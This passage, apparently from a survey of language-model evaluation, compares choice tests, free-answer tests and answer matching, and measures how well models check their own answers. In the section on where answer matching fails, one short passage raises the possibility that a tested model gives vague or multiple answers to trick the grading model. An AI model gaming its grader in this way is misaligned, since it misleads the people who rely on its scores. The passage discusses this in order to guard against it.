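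A test that ranks models differently depending on the brackets can't agree closely with any other test. This probably explains much of the low τ on A-OKVQA, where the rankings were especially unstable. But τ was only 0.52 even on HRBench-4K, where the rankings were the most stable. The researchers also tried showing each model its own free answer before it chose an option, but this did not consistently restore the free-answer ranking. Some of the disagreement may come from the grading, because a language model graded the free answers and the researchers did not systematically check its grades.

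### The case for choice tests

The best evidence for choice tests comes from comparing many models on short-answer questions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, gave 60 open models GSM8K's school mathematics problems and collected their wrong answers. They used these as distractors in choice tests with two to eight options. Scores on the seven versions correlated with scores on the original problems at 0.80 to 0.88. Swapping the distractors or reordering the options changed a model's score by only about one point.

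When the researchers replaced the wrong options, which came from models' own wrong answers, with random numbers near the right answer, the average correlation between choice scores and free-answer scores fell from 0.86 to 0.71. A typical mistake is likely to lead to one of the options taken from models' answers, but not to one of the random numbers.

Choice tests are also faster and avoid some grading errors. Testing one 32-billion-parameter model on GSM8K took 7 hours when it wrote out its solutions and 13 minutes when the researchers compared the probabilities of four answer letters. The GSM8K grading program looks for a number after a particular marker, so a model that solved the problem gets no credit if it replies "She sold six clips in total". Zhang and colleagues found that replies the program couldn't read made up a considerable share of the answers marked wrong, especially from small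 models and from models with extra training in following instructions. Some of the difference between choice scores and free-answer scores therefore comes from grading errors in the free-answer test.

The choice scores in this study measure how well a model does when it has to name a letter immediately, so they don't estimate its full ability on these problems. The original test lets a model work through a problem before answering. LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, the best of the 60 models, got 61% right on the choice version, and it may well do better when it can write out the solution.

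### What a wide spread of models does to a correlation

The largest of the 60 models, Qwen1.5-72B, has about 1,200 times as many parameters as the smallest, Flan-T5-60M. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model's score in each format is the sum of its general strength and a part specific to that format, and that these parts are independent. If the strengths have variance S across models and the format-specific parts each have variance F, then

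correlation between formats = S / (S + F)

Suppose the format-specific parts have a standard deviation of 5 points, so F is 25. If the models' strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, S is 400 and the correlation is 0.94. If the tester keeps only models of similar strength, with a standard deviation of 4 points, S is 16 and the correlation falls to 0.39. The options distort each score as much as before, but the models now differ so little that the distortion can change their order.

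In the four-option test, 26 of the 60 models scored below 27%, where guessing would give 25%. These models presumably also write few correct solutions, so they cluster at the bottom of both scales. Part of the correlation comes from the gap between this cluster and the strong models. Zhang and colleagues report one correlation for all 60 models, so it is unclear how well the choice test would separate, say, the best ten.

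The published averages in LongAudioSpan allow a direct check. They cover 12 models, three of which ran both with and without a reasoning mode, giving 15 sets of scores. Choice accuracy and written-answer scores correlate at 0.93 across all 15 sets, 0.60 across the ten from open models, and just under 0.5 across the five from commercial models. Correlations from so few models are very uncertain, but these fit the calculation. Gemini 3 Flash ranks fourth of the five commercial models when it chooses answers and first when it writes them, but every commercial model beats every open model in both formats.

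A wide spread of models therefore accounts for much of the strong correlation. The correlation can still be useful for decisions that involve large differences. For example, developers checking whether a model is improving during training compare a barely trained version with much better ones. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, studied this use with eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. They tested published versions of each model from different points in its training on mathematics, trivia, reading and programming. Across training, choice scores correlated with free-answer scores at 0.71 in mathematics and at about 0.87 in the other three subjects. The choice tests and other low-compute versions they tried were 35 times faster on average. Hangya and colleagues recommend them for monitoring training between occasional free-answer tests, not as a replacement.

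They also compared the models' average rankings in the two formats, and the rank correlation ranged from 0.67 to 1.00 depending on the subject and the distractors. These correlations are based on very few models, and the p-value of 0.04 printed beside each correlation of 0.90 matches a ranking of five models, not eight.

The correlation of 1.00 came from a trivia test in which the researchers drew the wrong options at random from the answers to other questions. One question asked which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment. The listed answer was Norway, and the random options were "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6". This version ranked the models exactly as their free answers did, while a version with plausible wrong options, in this case Germany, Italy and Poland, reached 0.90. A model can reject "Ballet" without knowing any legal history, so the agreement probably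 arose because better models were better at both tasks. Almost any test that tracks a model's general progress would probably have produced a similar ranking.

Even for monitoring, the score has to compare answers. Hangya and colleagues also tried scoring models by the probability of the correct answer alone. In mathematics this worked about as well as the choice test. On the trivia questions it ranked the models almost in reverse, with a correlation of −0.90, and in programming the correlation was −0.43. A model can give the reference answer a lower probability than another model does and still be more likely to write a correct answer, because it may give more probability to another correct wording or even less to wrong answers.

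### Which questions a model can answer

Choice scores can rank models correctly even when they are a poor guide to which answers each model can write. If every model guessed blindly whenever it couldn't write the answer, a large enough choice test would rank the models by how many answers they can write. But a model that can write 40% of the answers would choose correctly on 55% of four-option questions, and more than a quarter of its correct choices would be lucky guesses.

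Two gradings of the same questions will also agree on some of them by chance. Scott's π is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. If Pₒ is the share of questions on which the two gradings agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ depends on m, the average of the shares of answers that the two gradings mark as correct. Two gradings that mark answers as correct at random with probability m will both mark "correct" on m² of the questions and both mark "wrong" on (1 − m)², so Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)². π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa has the same form but calculates Pₑ from each grading's own share of correct answers, so π is lower than kappa when one grading marks more answers as correct than the other.

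Chandak and colleagues compared several ways of testing Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest competition problems in the MATH benchmark. They gave the model each problem without options, and a program checked its final answer against the correct formula to determine whether it had solved the problem. They then used π to measure how well each method agreed with these results. For the choice test, they used the multiple-choice version of MATH built by Zhang and colleagues.

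| Method | What Qwen2.5-7B has to do | π |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood scoring | Nothing; the tester compares the probabilities of the options | 0.07 |
| Choice test | Choose one of the options | 0.26 |
| Separate checking | Accept the correct option and reject each wrong one | 0.43 |
| Judging by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference answer | Write an answer | 0.72 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | Write an answer | 0.97 |
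| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | Write an answer | 0.98 |

Qwen2.5-7B got about 50% of the problems right by separate checking, close to the 52% or so it got by answer matching. But a π of 0.43 with these averages means that the two gradings agree on only about 71 or 72 of every 100 problems. Of the other 28 or so, the model passes the check on about 13 that it can't solve and fails it on about 15 that it can. These errors nearly cancel, so the averages alone overstate how well separate checking substitutes for writing.

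In 85% of the disagreements between the two tests, the model chose the right answer but wrote a wrong one, so the errors don't cancel. Together with the π of 0.26, this implies that out of every 100 problems, the model would choose correctly but write a wrong answer on about 29, and do the reverse on about 5. The choice score would then be about 24 points higher than the free-answer score.

Likelihood scoring did worst, at close to chance. The model had no opportunity to work out a solution before the tester compared the probabilities, and few people can judge an answer to a competition problem without working through it. The result is therefore weak evidence about likelihood scoring on questions that need no working, such as the grammar pairs.

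The table makes answer matching look somewhat better than it should. Answer matching grades the same written answer that the program graded, so the two can disagree only if one makes a grading mistake. The choice test and separate checking make the model attempt the problem again under different conditions, and a model that solves a problem once may fail on the next attempt. Even two written answers to the same problem, phrased in different ways, wouldn't agree perfectly, so their agreement would be a fairer standard for the choice test than a perfect 1. But random variation between attempts would be about equally likely to favour either format, so it can't explain why the disagreements went so heavily in one direction.

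In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on four sets of questions in Chinese and English. They report a relatively low correlation between the models' choices and their long written answers to the same questions.

LongAudioSpan gives more detail because it scores written answers from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. The counts of recognition-only items (19%) and production-only items (6%) treat scores of at least 0.8 as right and scores of at most 0.2 as wrong. Another analysis includes the scores in between. It pairs a question on which a model chose the right answer with one on which it chose a wrong answer, and measures how often the written answer to the first scores higher, counting ties as half. The result would be 50% if choices carried no information about the quality of written answers,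 and 100% if the written answer to the first question always scored higher. For the five commercial models together, it was 65%.

These models' written answers scored 54% on average when they chose correctly and 34% when they chose wrongly. For Gemini 3 Flash, the average after a wrong choice was 44%. A wrong choice is therefore only weak evidence that a model can't write a good answer. For example, all five models answered the summary question in their own words but chose wrongly from the list.

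### How answer matching works

Comparisons like these require a reliable way to grade free answers. Answer matching does this in four steps:

1. The tester takes a question that has a known correct answer, and removes the options if there are any.
2. The model being tested sees only the question and writes a reply.
3. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reply and the known correct answer, which serves as the reference.
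4. The matcher decides whether the reply gives the same answer as the reference. The score is the share of replies that do.

Suppose a model is asked about the jacket that costs $84 after a 30% discount, and it replies that the original price was "a hundred and twenty dollars". The matcher only has to check that this matches the reference answer, $120. A judge without the reference has to work out the price itself, and if it makes the same mistake as the model, it will accept a wrong answer. This is why DeepSeek-V3 reached a π of 0.98 as a matcher on MATH but only 0.72 as a judge.

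No program can reliably grade free answers to the questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so Chandak and colleagues hand-graded about 800 replies per benchmark, drawn from four strong models. Two of the researchers compared each reply with the reference answer, often using web searches and calculators. On both benchmarks, even the small model Qwen3-4B, when given the reference answer, agreed with a human grader almost as closely as the two humans agreed with each other. Judges without the reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of the errors made by the strongest of them came from accepting wrong answers.

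The choice of matcher seems to matter little, since the rankings of the 17 models stayed highly stable with three different matchers, and there was no sign that matchers favoured their own answers. The news study graded its free answers in much the same way, and its three graders agreed on 805 of 850 replies. Chandak and colleagues also found that answer matching costs no more than a choice test, because the matcher adds little expense and models write shorter replies when they have no options to discuss. They argue that the method has become reliable only with recent models, so testers a few years earlier had good reason to prefer multiple choice.

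### Where answer matching fails

Answer matching needs questions with one correct answer, apart from differences in wording, and many multiple-choice questions don't qualify. Some make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following options is correct?" Others have several good answers, only one of which is listed. Chandak and colleagues had a model rate how well each of the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro would work without options, and kept about 5,500. The human graders reviewed a sample of 800 of these and judged only 493 to be specific enough and limited to one answer. A larger share of the questions in GPQA Diamond qualified, 126 of 198.

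The questions that remain after filtering are not a fair sample of the original benchmark. Answers in mathematics, physics and engineering are often numbers, so those subjects lose fewer questions than the humanities. A model's score may therefore change because the mix of subjects has changed, and a fair comparison has to use the same filtered questions in both formats, as Chandak and colleagues did for their rankings. Writing new questions for free-answer testing avoids this problem. The question writers for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, were asked to write questions with short, indisputable answers that were unlikely to change over time.

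A model could also try to trick the matcher, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test this. They suggest reporting a choice score alongside the free-answer score, because a model that does well only when another model grades it would look suspicious. Choice tests would remain useful as a safeguard because a program grades them by comparing the chosen letter with the correct one, so a model's wording cannot affect its score.

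For some tasks, a single reference answer is of little use. If the reference summary of the Ibrahim story says that the prize has gone unclaimed, a matcher will accept "Nobody won the Ibrahim prize this year". It should reject "Mr Ibrahim offers $5m to African leaders who govern well and then leave office" as a different statement, even though that summary is just as faithful to the article. Two correct proofs of a theorem may have no steps in common, and a good translation may differ from the reference in almost every word. Testers can run code to see whether it works and grade longer answers against a list of criteria, as LongAudioSpan does. But to grade a summary's faithfulness, a person or a model has to check each claim against the article, and *Averaging Bias* found that models still make mistakes at this.

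## How the gap between writing and checking is defined and measured

When there is no reference answer, developers often have a model check its own drafts. Whether this helps depends on how well the model checks compared with how well it writes. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap, but they use that name and close variants of it for at least three measures: how much more accurate a model's checking is than its writing, how much its answers improve when it discards the ones it judges to be wrong, and how often its judgments agree with what it wrote. A model can do well on one and badly on another.

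### Checking accuracy minus writing accuracy

The simplest measure subtracts the share of questions a model answers correctly from the share of answers it judges correctly. This difference can mislead even when both figures are accurate. Suppose a model writes correct answers 90% of the time and approves every answer it writes. Its judgments are 90% accurate, but its checking adds nothing. A second model writes equally well and accepts 90% of its right answers and only 10% of its wrong ones. Its judgments are also 90% accurate, so the difference is zero for both models. Yet 99% of the answers the second model accepts are right, compared with 90% for the first.

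A model can also show a large difference without being good at checking. If it writes correct answers 20% of the time and rejects every answer it writes, its checking accuracy is 80%, which is 60 points above its writing accuracy, even though it rejects all its correct answers. Guessing also inflates the difference, because a guess is far more likely to be right in checking than in writing.

### The gain from filtering

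Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap by what checking achieves. A model writes many answers to a question, judges each one and keeps those it accepts. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. If a is the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the model accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

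gain = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f) − a

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and half are right. It then accepts 80% of the right answers (40) and 30% of the wrong ones (15). Of the 55 accepted answers, 40 are right, or 73%, a gain of 23 points over the original 50%. The model has to write about 1.8 answers for each one it accepts.

The gain is positive when the model accepts its right answers more often than its wrong ones, and negative when it accepts the wrong ones more often. It is zero when the model accepts both equally often, as a model that approves everything does.

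The general definition also covers checkers that give scores instead of verdicts, and checkers that are not the model that wrote the answers. For a writer f and a checker g, it is

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

where J is average accuracy over the questions. Reweighting multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that depends on g's score. With a simple filter, the weight is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest.

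A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. Going from 50% to 60% or from 90% to 92% gives a relative gap of 0.2. However, a few questions can dominate the average, because a question can add at most 1 to the sum, but one that falls from 99% to 50% subtracts 49.

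### Results by model size and checking method

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have had no extra training in following instructions. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged its own answers in several ways. One method compares the probabilities of "Correct" and "Incorrect" as the model's next word and keeps the highest-scoring 20% of answers. In two others, the model writes a short justification, then gives either a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance. The table shows the gain in percentage points for the Qwen-1.5 family, with model size in billions of parameters.

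| Size | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Probability of "Correct" | Written verdict | Written score of 8 or more | Tournament, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 1.8 | 32.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 50.2 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 53.2 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 14 | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 70.3 | −2.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
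| 72 | 74.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 6.4 |

Most of the gains are small, and whether a model seems able to check its own work depends on the checking method. The 14-billion-parameter model loses 5.6 points when it judges by probability and gains 1.8 when it writes out a verdict. The methods also catch different mistakes, so combining them can help. Qwen-2 1.5B, a model from the next generation, gains 5.3 points from the probability method, 2.8 from written scores, and 7.7 when an answer has to pass both.

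The relative gap, measured with written scores, mostly grows with model size, though the absolute gain does not grow steadily. In the Qwen-1.5 family, the relative gap rises from about 3% at 1.8 billion parameters to 15% at 72 billion. Song and colleagues describe the growth as monotonic, but their figures dip from 6.9% at 4 billion to 5.5% at 7 billion. The pattern disappeared in two of the three families of instruction-trained models they tried.

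The paper also states that small models cannot improve in this way, and that nearly every method failed to improve Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. Its results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Qwen-2 0.5B improved with seven of the eight variants, by up to 4.6 points, and Llama-2 7B never lost accuracy.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 models by less than one point at every size, and it lowered the accuracy of several models from other families. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, so checking adds no information. But they tested this only with the probability method, which was the least reliable in mathematics. Davidson and colleagues reply that a gap does exist, but only for facts that a model has seen a certain amount in training.

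Sudoku should be the opposite case, because checking a completed grid takes far less work than finding one. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, but most models gained nothing and some lost accuracy. Even a simple check has several steps, and a model that can't carry them out reliably doesn't benefit from checking being easier in principle. The relative gap can also be unstable. Llama-3 70B lost only 0.8 points, but its relative gap was −36%.

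When Song and colleagues had one model check another's answers, gains were larger with stronger checkers and smaller with stronger writers, probably because stronger writers' remaining mistakes are harder to spot. They also repeatedly trained models on the answers those models had accepted. After two or three rounds, the gain had fallen almost to zero. The models were right more often on a single attempt, but with many attempts per question they found a correct answer to fewer questions than before. This loss of variety did not occur when the researchers used the true answers to filter the training data, so it probably came from training on mistakes the models had approved.

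### Later tests with stronger models

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and calculated the gain as in the example of the 100 answers. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when a model from another family checked them. The gain from self-checking was minimal for the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

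Differences between the models tested may explain why this seems to contradict Song and colleagues' finding that the relative gap grows with scale. They tested older models, and older families such as Llama 3 still gained from checking in the later study. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already check their work while they write, which would leave few errors for a separate check to find. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If they are right, a small gap in a reasoning model doesn't mean that the model checks badly, because its written answers already include the benefit of checking.

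A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from checking itself, but it can add much more when it checks a weaker model. This arithmetic explains part of the pattern, but not why models that wrote more accurate answers accepted a larger share of their own wrong ones. Models were also more likely to accept another model's wrong answer the more that model's answers resembled their own. Because accuracy at checking rose along with accuracy at writing, measuring only checking accuracy would have hidden this problem.

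Gains were also larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on tests of knowledge, which agrees with Song and colleagues' results on Sudoku and Natural Questions.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, on all seven benchmarks, agreement among models from other families picked better answers from DeepSeek-V3.2's candidates than DeepSeek-V3.2 itself did. The paper concludes that a model cannot judge its own candidates. That goes too far, because DeepSeek-V3.2's choices could be worse than the other models' and still be better than taking its first answer.

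Training can also improve one ability without improving the other. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model to write better solutions did not make it better at checking them, but training it only to check solutions made the ones it wrote better.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Pooling answers to different questions can make a model's checking seem to improve its accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, so it is right half the time overall. It can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones on either question, but it can tell which question is hard, so it accepts 90% of its answers to the easy question and 10% of its answers to the hard one. Of the accepted answers, 82% are right, an apparent gain of 32 points. But if the model answers each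 question repeatedly until it accepts an answer, its accuracy is still 90% on the easy question and 10% on the hard one.

Song and colleagues avoid this by filtering the answers to each question separately and then averaging. Lu and colleagues use the pooled share, which they treat as the accuracy a model approaches if it keeps trying until it accepts an answer. This is correct for a single question, but the pooled share can overstate that accuracy over a whole benchmark. When they tested repeated attempts, with up to ten per question, their measure still predicted fairly well which pairs of writer and checker would gain most.

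In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions, and 20.9% of the answers were right. A grading program that knew the correct results then selected one answer per question. To imitate a weaker checker, the researchers flipped some of the program's verdicts at random.

| Verdicts flipped | Questions right after selection (%) | Gain over a single answer (points) | Shortfall from perfect selection (points) |
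|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 56.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 53.1 | 32.2 | 24.1 |
| 30% | 28.7 | 7.8 | 48.5 |
| 50% | 21.1 | 0.2 | 56.1 |

With 10% of the checker's verdicts flipped, about 70% of all accepted answers are right, but selection gets only 53% of the questions right, losing almost half of the gain that a perfect checker would achieve. Many of the right answers in the pool belong to questions the model usually gets right anyway, and on 23% of the questions none of the 32 answers was right.

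The last column is also called the generation-verification gap in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025). It is the share of questions with at least one right answer among K attempts, minus the share on which the checker selects a right one. A large gap by this definition is a sign of poor checking, whereas a large gap by Song and colleagues' definition is a sign of useful checking. The perfect checker in the table has a gap of zero by this definition and 56 points by Song and colleagues'.

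Researchers at OpenAI had already compared answers to the same question in 2022. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, wanted to know whether models could tell that their answers were flawed, and whether they could explain the flaws to people. They trained models to write answers, judge them and criticise them, and compared three figures:

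- G, for generator, is the average quality of an answer.
- D, for discriminator, is the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates higher.
- C, for critique, is the quality when the model criticises both answers and keeps the one with the less serious valid criticism, as judged by a person.

If D exceeds G, the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. Saunders and colleagues preferred this comparison to measuring how accurately a model checks answers, because a model can improve that accuracy just by recognising hard questions. If D also exceeds C, the model detects some flaws that it doesn't put into words. In one example, a model asked to describe a story's setting wrote that it was a medieval kingdom, and a useful criticism was that the setting was a video game.

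D and C exceeded G except where models could not do the task at all. D exceeded C for summaries and a logic puzzle, but C exceeded D for addition and reading comprehension. The difference between D and C on summaries was about the same for small and large models. Saunders and colleagues warn that a model may rate summaries partly by recognising the style of a writer whose work was often flawed, so a high D doesn't prove that the model found the flaw. The comparison also slightly favours C, because a person discards the model's invalid criticisms.

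### Agreement between what a model writes and what it accepts

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) uses this example to introduce generator-validator consistency, the share of cases in which a model's judgment of its answer matches what it was asked to write. Researchers can measure it from the model's outputs alone, without knowing the correct answers.

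If a test only counted how often a model approves its own answers, a model that approves everything would score 100%. Li and colleagues prevent this in two ways. In three of their six tasks, they ask at random for a correct answer or a deliberately wrong one, and the model counts as consistent only if it then accepts answers meant to be correct and rejects those meant to be wrong. In the other three, the model chooses between two texts in random order. For example, when asked for the real first name of the actor Bruce Willis, it writes one correct and one misleading answer, such as "Walter" and "John", and must later pick the one it offered as correct.

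Random answers would be consistent half the time. GPT-4 averaged 75.8%, GPT-3.5 79.1% and the open model Alpaca-30B 59.9%. Consistency varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 was consistent on 95.3% of factual questions but on only 52.0% of items where it had to write as a persona whose beliefs conflicted with the task. An inconsistent result doesn't show whether the model wrote something other than what it was asked for or misjudged what it wrote.

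A model whose judgments always agree with its written answers can still be wrong every time. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B on cases where its writing and judgment agreed, which raised its average consistency to 94.1% after three rounds. Accuracy also improved in most tasks. But in a task that involved changing one number in an equation, writing accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.5% between the second and third rounds, while consistency stayed at about 97%.

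Newer models are still inconsistent. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran twelve such tests on ten models and adjusted the scores so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When a model had to give a valid example of a concept and later judge it, the average score was 0.89. When it had to give a correct answer with an incomplete reason, the average was −0.08, slightly worse than chance. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on a test in which models rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then answered it.

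Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that more consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes in a doctor-validated collection, even after controlling for medical knowledge. This is weak evidence that consistency itself is harmful, because they tested only ten models. The link across models weakened considerably when they excluded the test on incomplete reasons, and within a single model, consistency did not predict which medical concepts caused mistakes. They also say they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. Still, the result is a reason not to treat high consistency as evidence of reliability.

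### Why a model may accept an answer and rarely write it

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can accept an answer it almost never writes without being inconsistent. Oganesson, the heaviest of the seven noble gases, is a correct reply to "Name a noble gas". A model that knows this should accept oganesson with a probability close to 1. But it will probably write "helium" or "neon", as most people would, because those words are far more common.

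They describe an idealised agent that is unsure which answers are right. It assigns a probability to each possible set of right answers and never writes an answer it believes is wrong. For example, given two candidates, A and B, the agent might write A nine times in ten when it believes both are right.

| What the agent believes | Probability | Chance that it then writes B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 0.6 | 0 |
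| Both are right | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Only B is right | 0.1 | 1 |

The agent judges B correct with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.40 but writes B with probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.13. The first probability is about three times the second, although both come from the same beliefs. If the agent were certain that both answers were right and preferred A 999 times in 1,000, it would always judge B correct but would write it only once in 1,000 times.

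A low output frequency alone doesn't show that a model can't write an answer. A tester can find out more by asking a question that has only that answer, such as "Which noble gas has atomic number 118?" The same caution applies to claims that a model has hidden knowledge, meaning facts that it recognises but doesn't write.

Rodriguez and colleagues prove an exact relation between the two probabilities. Let V be the probability that the agent judges an answer correct, G the probability that it writes the answer when asked for a correct one, and W the probability that it writes the same answer when asked for an incorrect one. As long as V is neither 0 nor 1,

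V / (1 − V) = (G / W) × r

The proof uses two equations. The agent writes an answer as correct only when it believes the answer is right, so G equals V times the average chance that it writes the answer when it holds that belief. For B, this is 0.13 = 0.40 × 0.325. Similarly, W equals (1 − V) times the average chance that the agent offers the answer as a wrong one when it believes the answer is wrong. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives the theorem, where r is the second average chance divided by the first.

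Suppose the example also includes an answer C that is certainly wrong, and that the agent picks B or C equally often when it needs a wrong answer and both qualify. Then W for B is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and r is 0.5 / 0.325, or about 1.54. The right-hand side is 0.13 / 0.30 × 1.54 = 0.67, which matches 0.40 / 0.60.

Nobody can measure r in a real model, so Rodriguez and colleagues assume that it is close to 1. They reason that a common word is likely to come up whether someone asks for right or wrong answers, so dividing G by W cancels out how common the word is. In the example, this assumption would put the probability that B is correct at 0.30. That estimate is too low, but it is much closer to 0.40 than is 0.13, the probability that the agent writes B.

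On real models, this frequency correction takes the log probability of an answer after the ordinary question and subtracts its log probability after a request for a wrong answer. A version that needs less computation instead subtracts the answer's log probability without any question, much like the PMI score in FIB. The researchers tested both on fixed sets of correct and incorrect answers to three kinds of task: following detailed instructions, writing Python programs and naming members of a category. To include correct but unlikely programs, they put the variable names of correct programs in capital letters.

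| Task | Measure | No correction | Without the question | Wrong-answer request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Correct answer scores higher (%) | 57.5 | 81.0 | 64.5 |
| Instructions | Correlation with the model's judgment | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Programs | Correct answer scores higher (%) | 65.7 | 72.9 | 71.1 |
| Programs | Correlation with the model's judgment | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Categories | Correct answer scores higher (%) | 66.9 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
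| Categories | Correlation with the model's judgment | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Both corrections made it easier to tell correct answers from incorrect ones by their probabilities. According to the paper's text, both also improved the correlation on every task, but the one that needs less computation lowered it from 0.34 to 0.22 for programs. Some of the apparent inconsistency between writing and judging therefore comes from how common the answers are, and some remains after the correction. Unlike the idealised agent, real models also sometimes write answers that they reject when asked.

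Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to make their corrected scores agree with their judgments, which improved both measures further in most cases. They did not show that this training improved the answers the models write on their own.

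## Models that recognise answers they do not produce

A model may rarely write "oganesson" because other correct answers are more common, but that can't explain why it gets a question with only one correct answer wrong, such as who wrote a particular book. If it picks the right author from a list but writes the wrong name without one, it may be unable to produce the name from the question alone. Its multiple-choice score then overstates what it can write. But if it only needs a better prompt or more attempts, the score may be a fair estimate of what a persistent user could get it to write.

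### Facts a model can check before it can write them

Researchers usually can't tell how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They used a language model to invent 25 facts in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias) and to state each fact in ten differently worded sentences. They then trained eight open models on the resulting 1,500 sentences, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

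The training text contained no questions. After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked every model to name the cure for the disease and, separately, to judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure. They asked both whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so a model couldn't do well by always replying "True".

In all eight models, the ability to check facts improved before the ability to write the answers. For a time, a model could check the facts much better than chance while writing almost none of the answers. Writing usually caught up after more training passes, and sooner in the larger models, but Phi-4 Mini still had a gap at the end of training. Training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not reveal the gap because it could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

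The gap reopened when the researchers trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of real facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to write the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts. A model can therefore lose the ability to write an answer and still recognise it, so testing only its ability to check answers would miss most of the loss.

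Davidson and colleagues also changed facts by putting a new answer into all the sentences about each one and training the models on those sentences. The models then wrote the new answer and almost never the old one, but they accepted both when checking answers. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. They point out that none of the new sentences said the old answer was wrong, and that real texts rarely do. If a company replaced its chief executive, a model in this state would write the new name but also confirm the old one. It would get full marks on a checking test whose wrong candidates had never run the company, but do badly on one that included the previous chief executive.

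### How the wrong candidates affect the checking score

Like a choice score, a checking score depends on how hard the wrong answers are to reject. For the invented facts, the false statements described in the paper's appendix pair an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali as the cure for malaria. A model that has learned how doctors treat malaria can reject that statement, but it might still accept Hoibalbali as the cure for any disease with a strange name. The early success at checking may therefore reflect less precise knowledge than writing the answer requires.

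Davidson and colleagues tested how the choice of wrong answer affects how often models reject it, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the US. They gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash false claims about which song held a certain rank in a certain week. Some claims named a random song from the top ten, and others named a song that had held the same rank up to five weeks earlier or later. Both models rejected the second kind less often. In the paper's regression, using a song from a neighbouring week lowered the odds of a correct rejection by about 42% for GPT-5.4 and 37% for Gemini 3 Flash. For example, if GPT-5.4 rejected 70% of the claims with random songs, it would reject about 58% of those with songs from neighbouring weeks.

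### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

The experiments with invented facts suggest that models go through three stages as they see a fact more often. At first they can neither check nor write it, then they can only check it, and finally they can do both. Davidson and colleagues looked for these stages in commercial models by asking about events from 2002 to 2024 that texts cover to different degrees. They used closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which many texts report, scores of NBA basketball games, which fewer report, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, which hardly anyone writes about for long. They made the wrong candidate answers by changing index values by up to 2%, basketball scores by up to 10 points and two of the five lottery numbers by up to 20.

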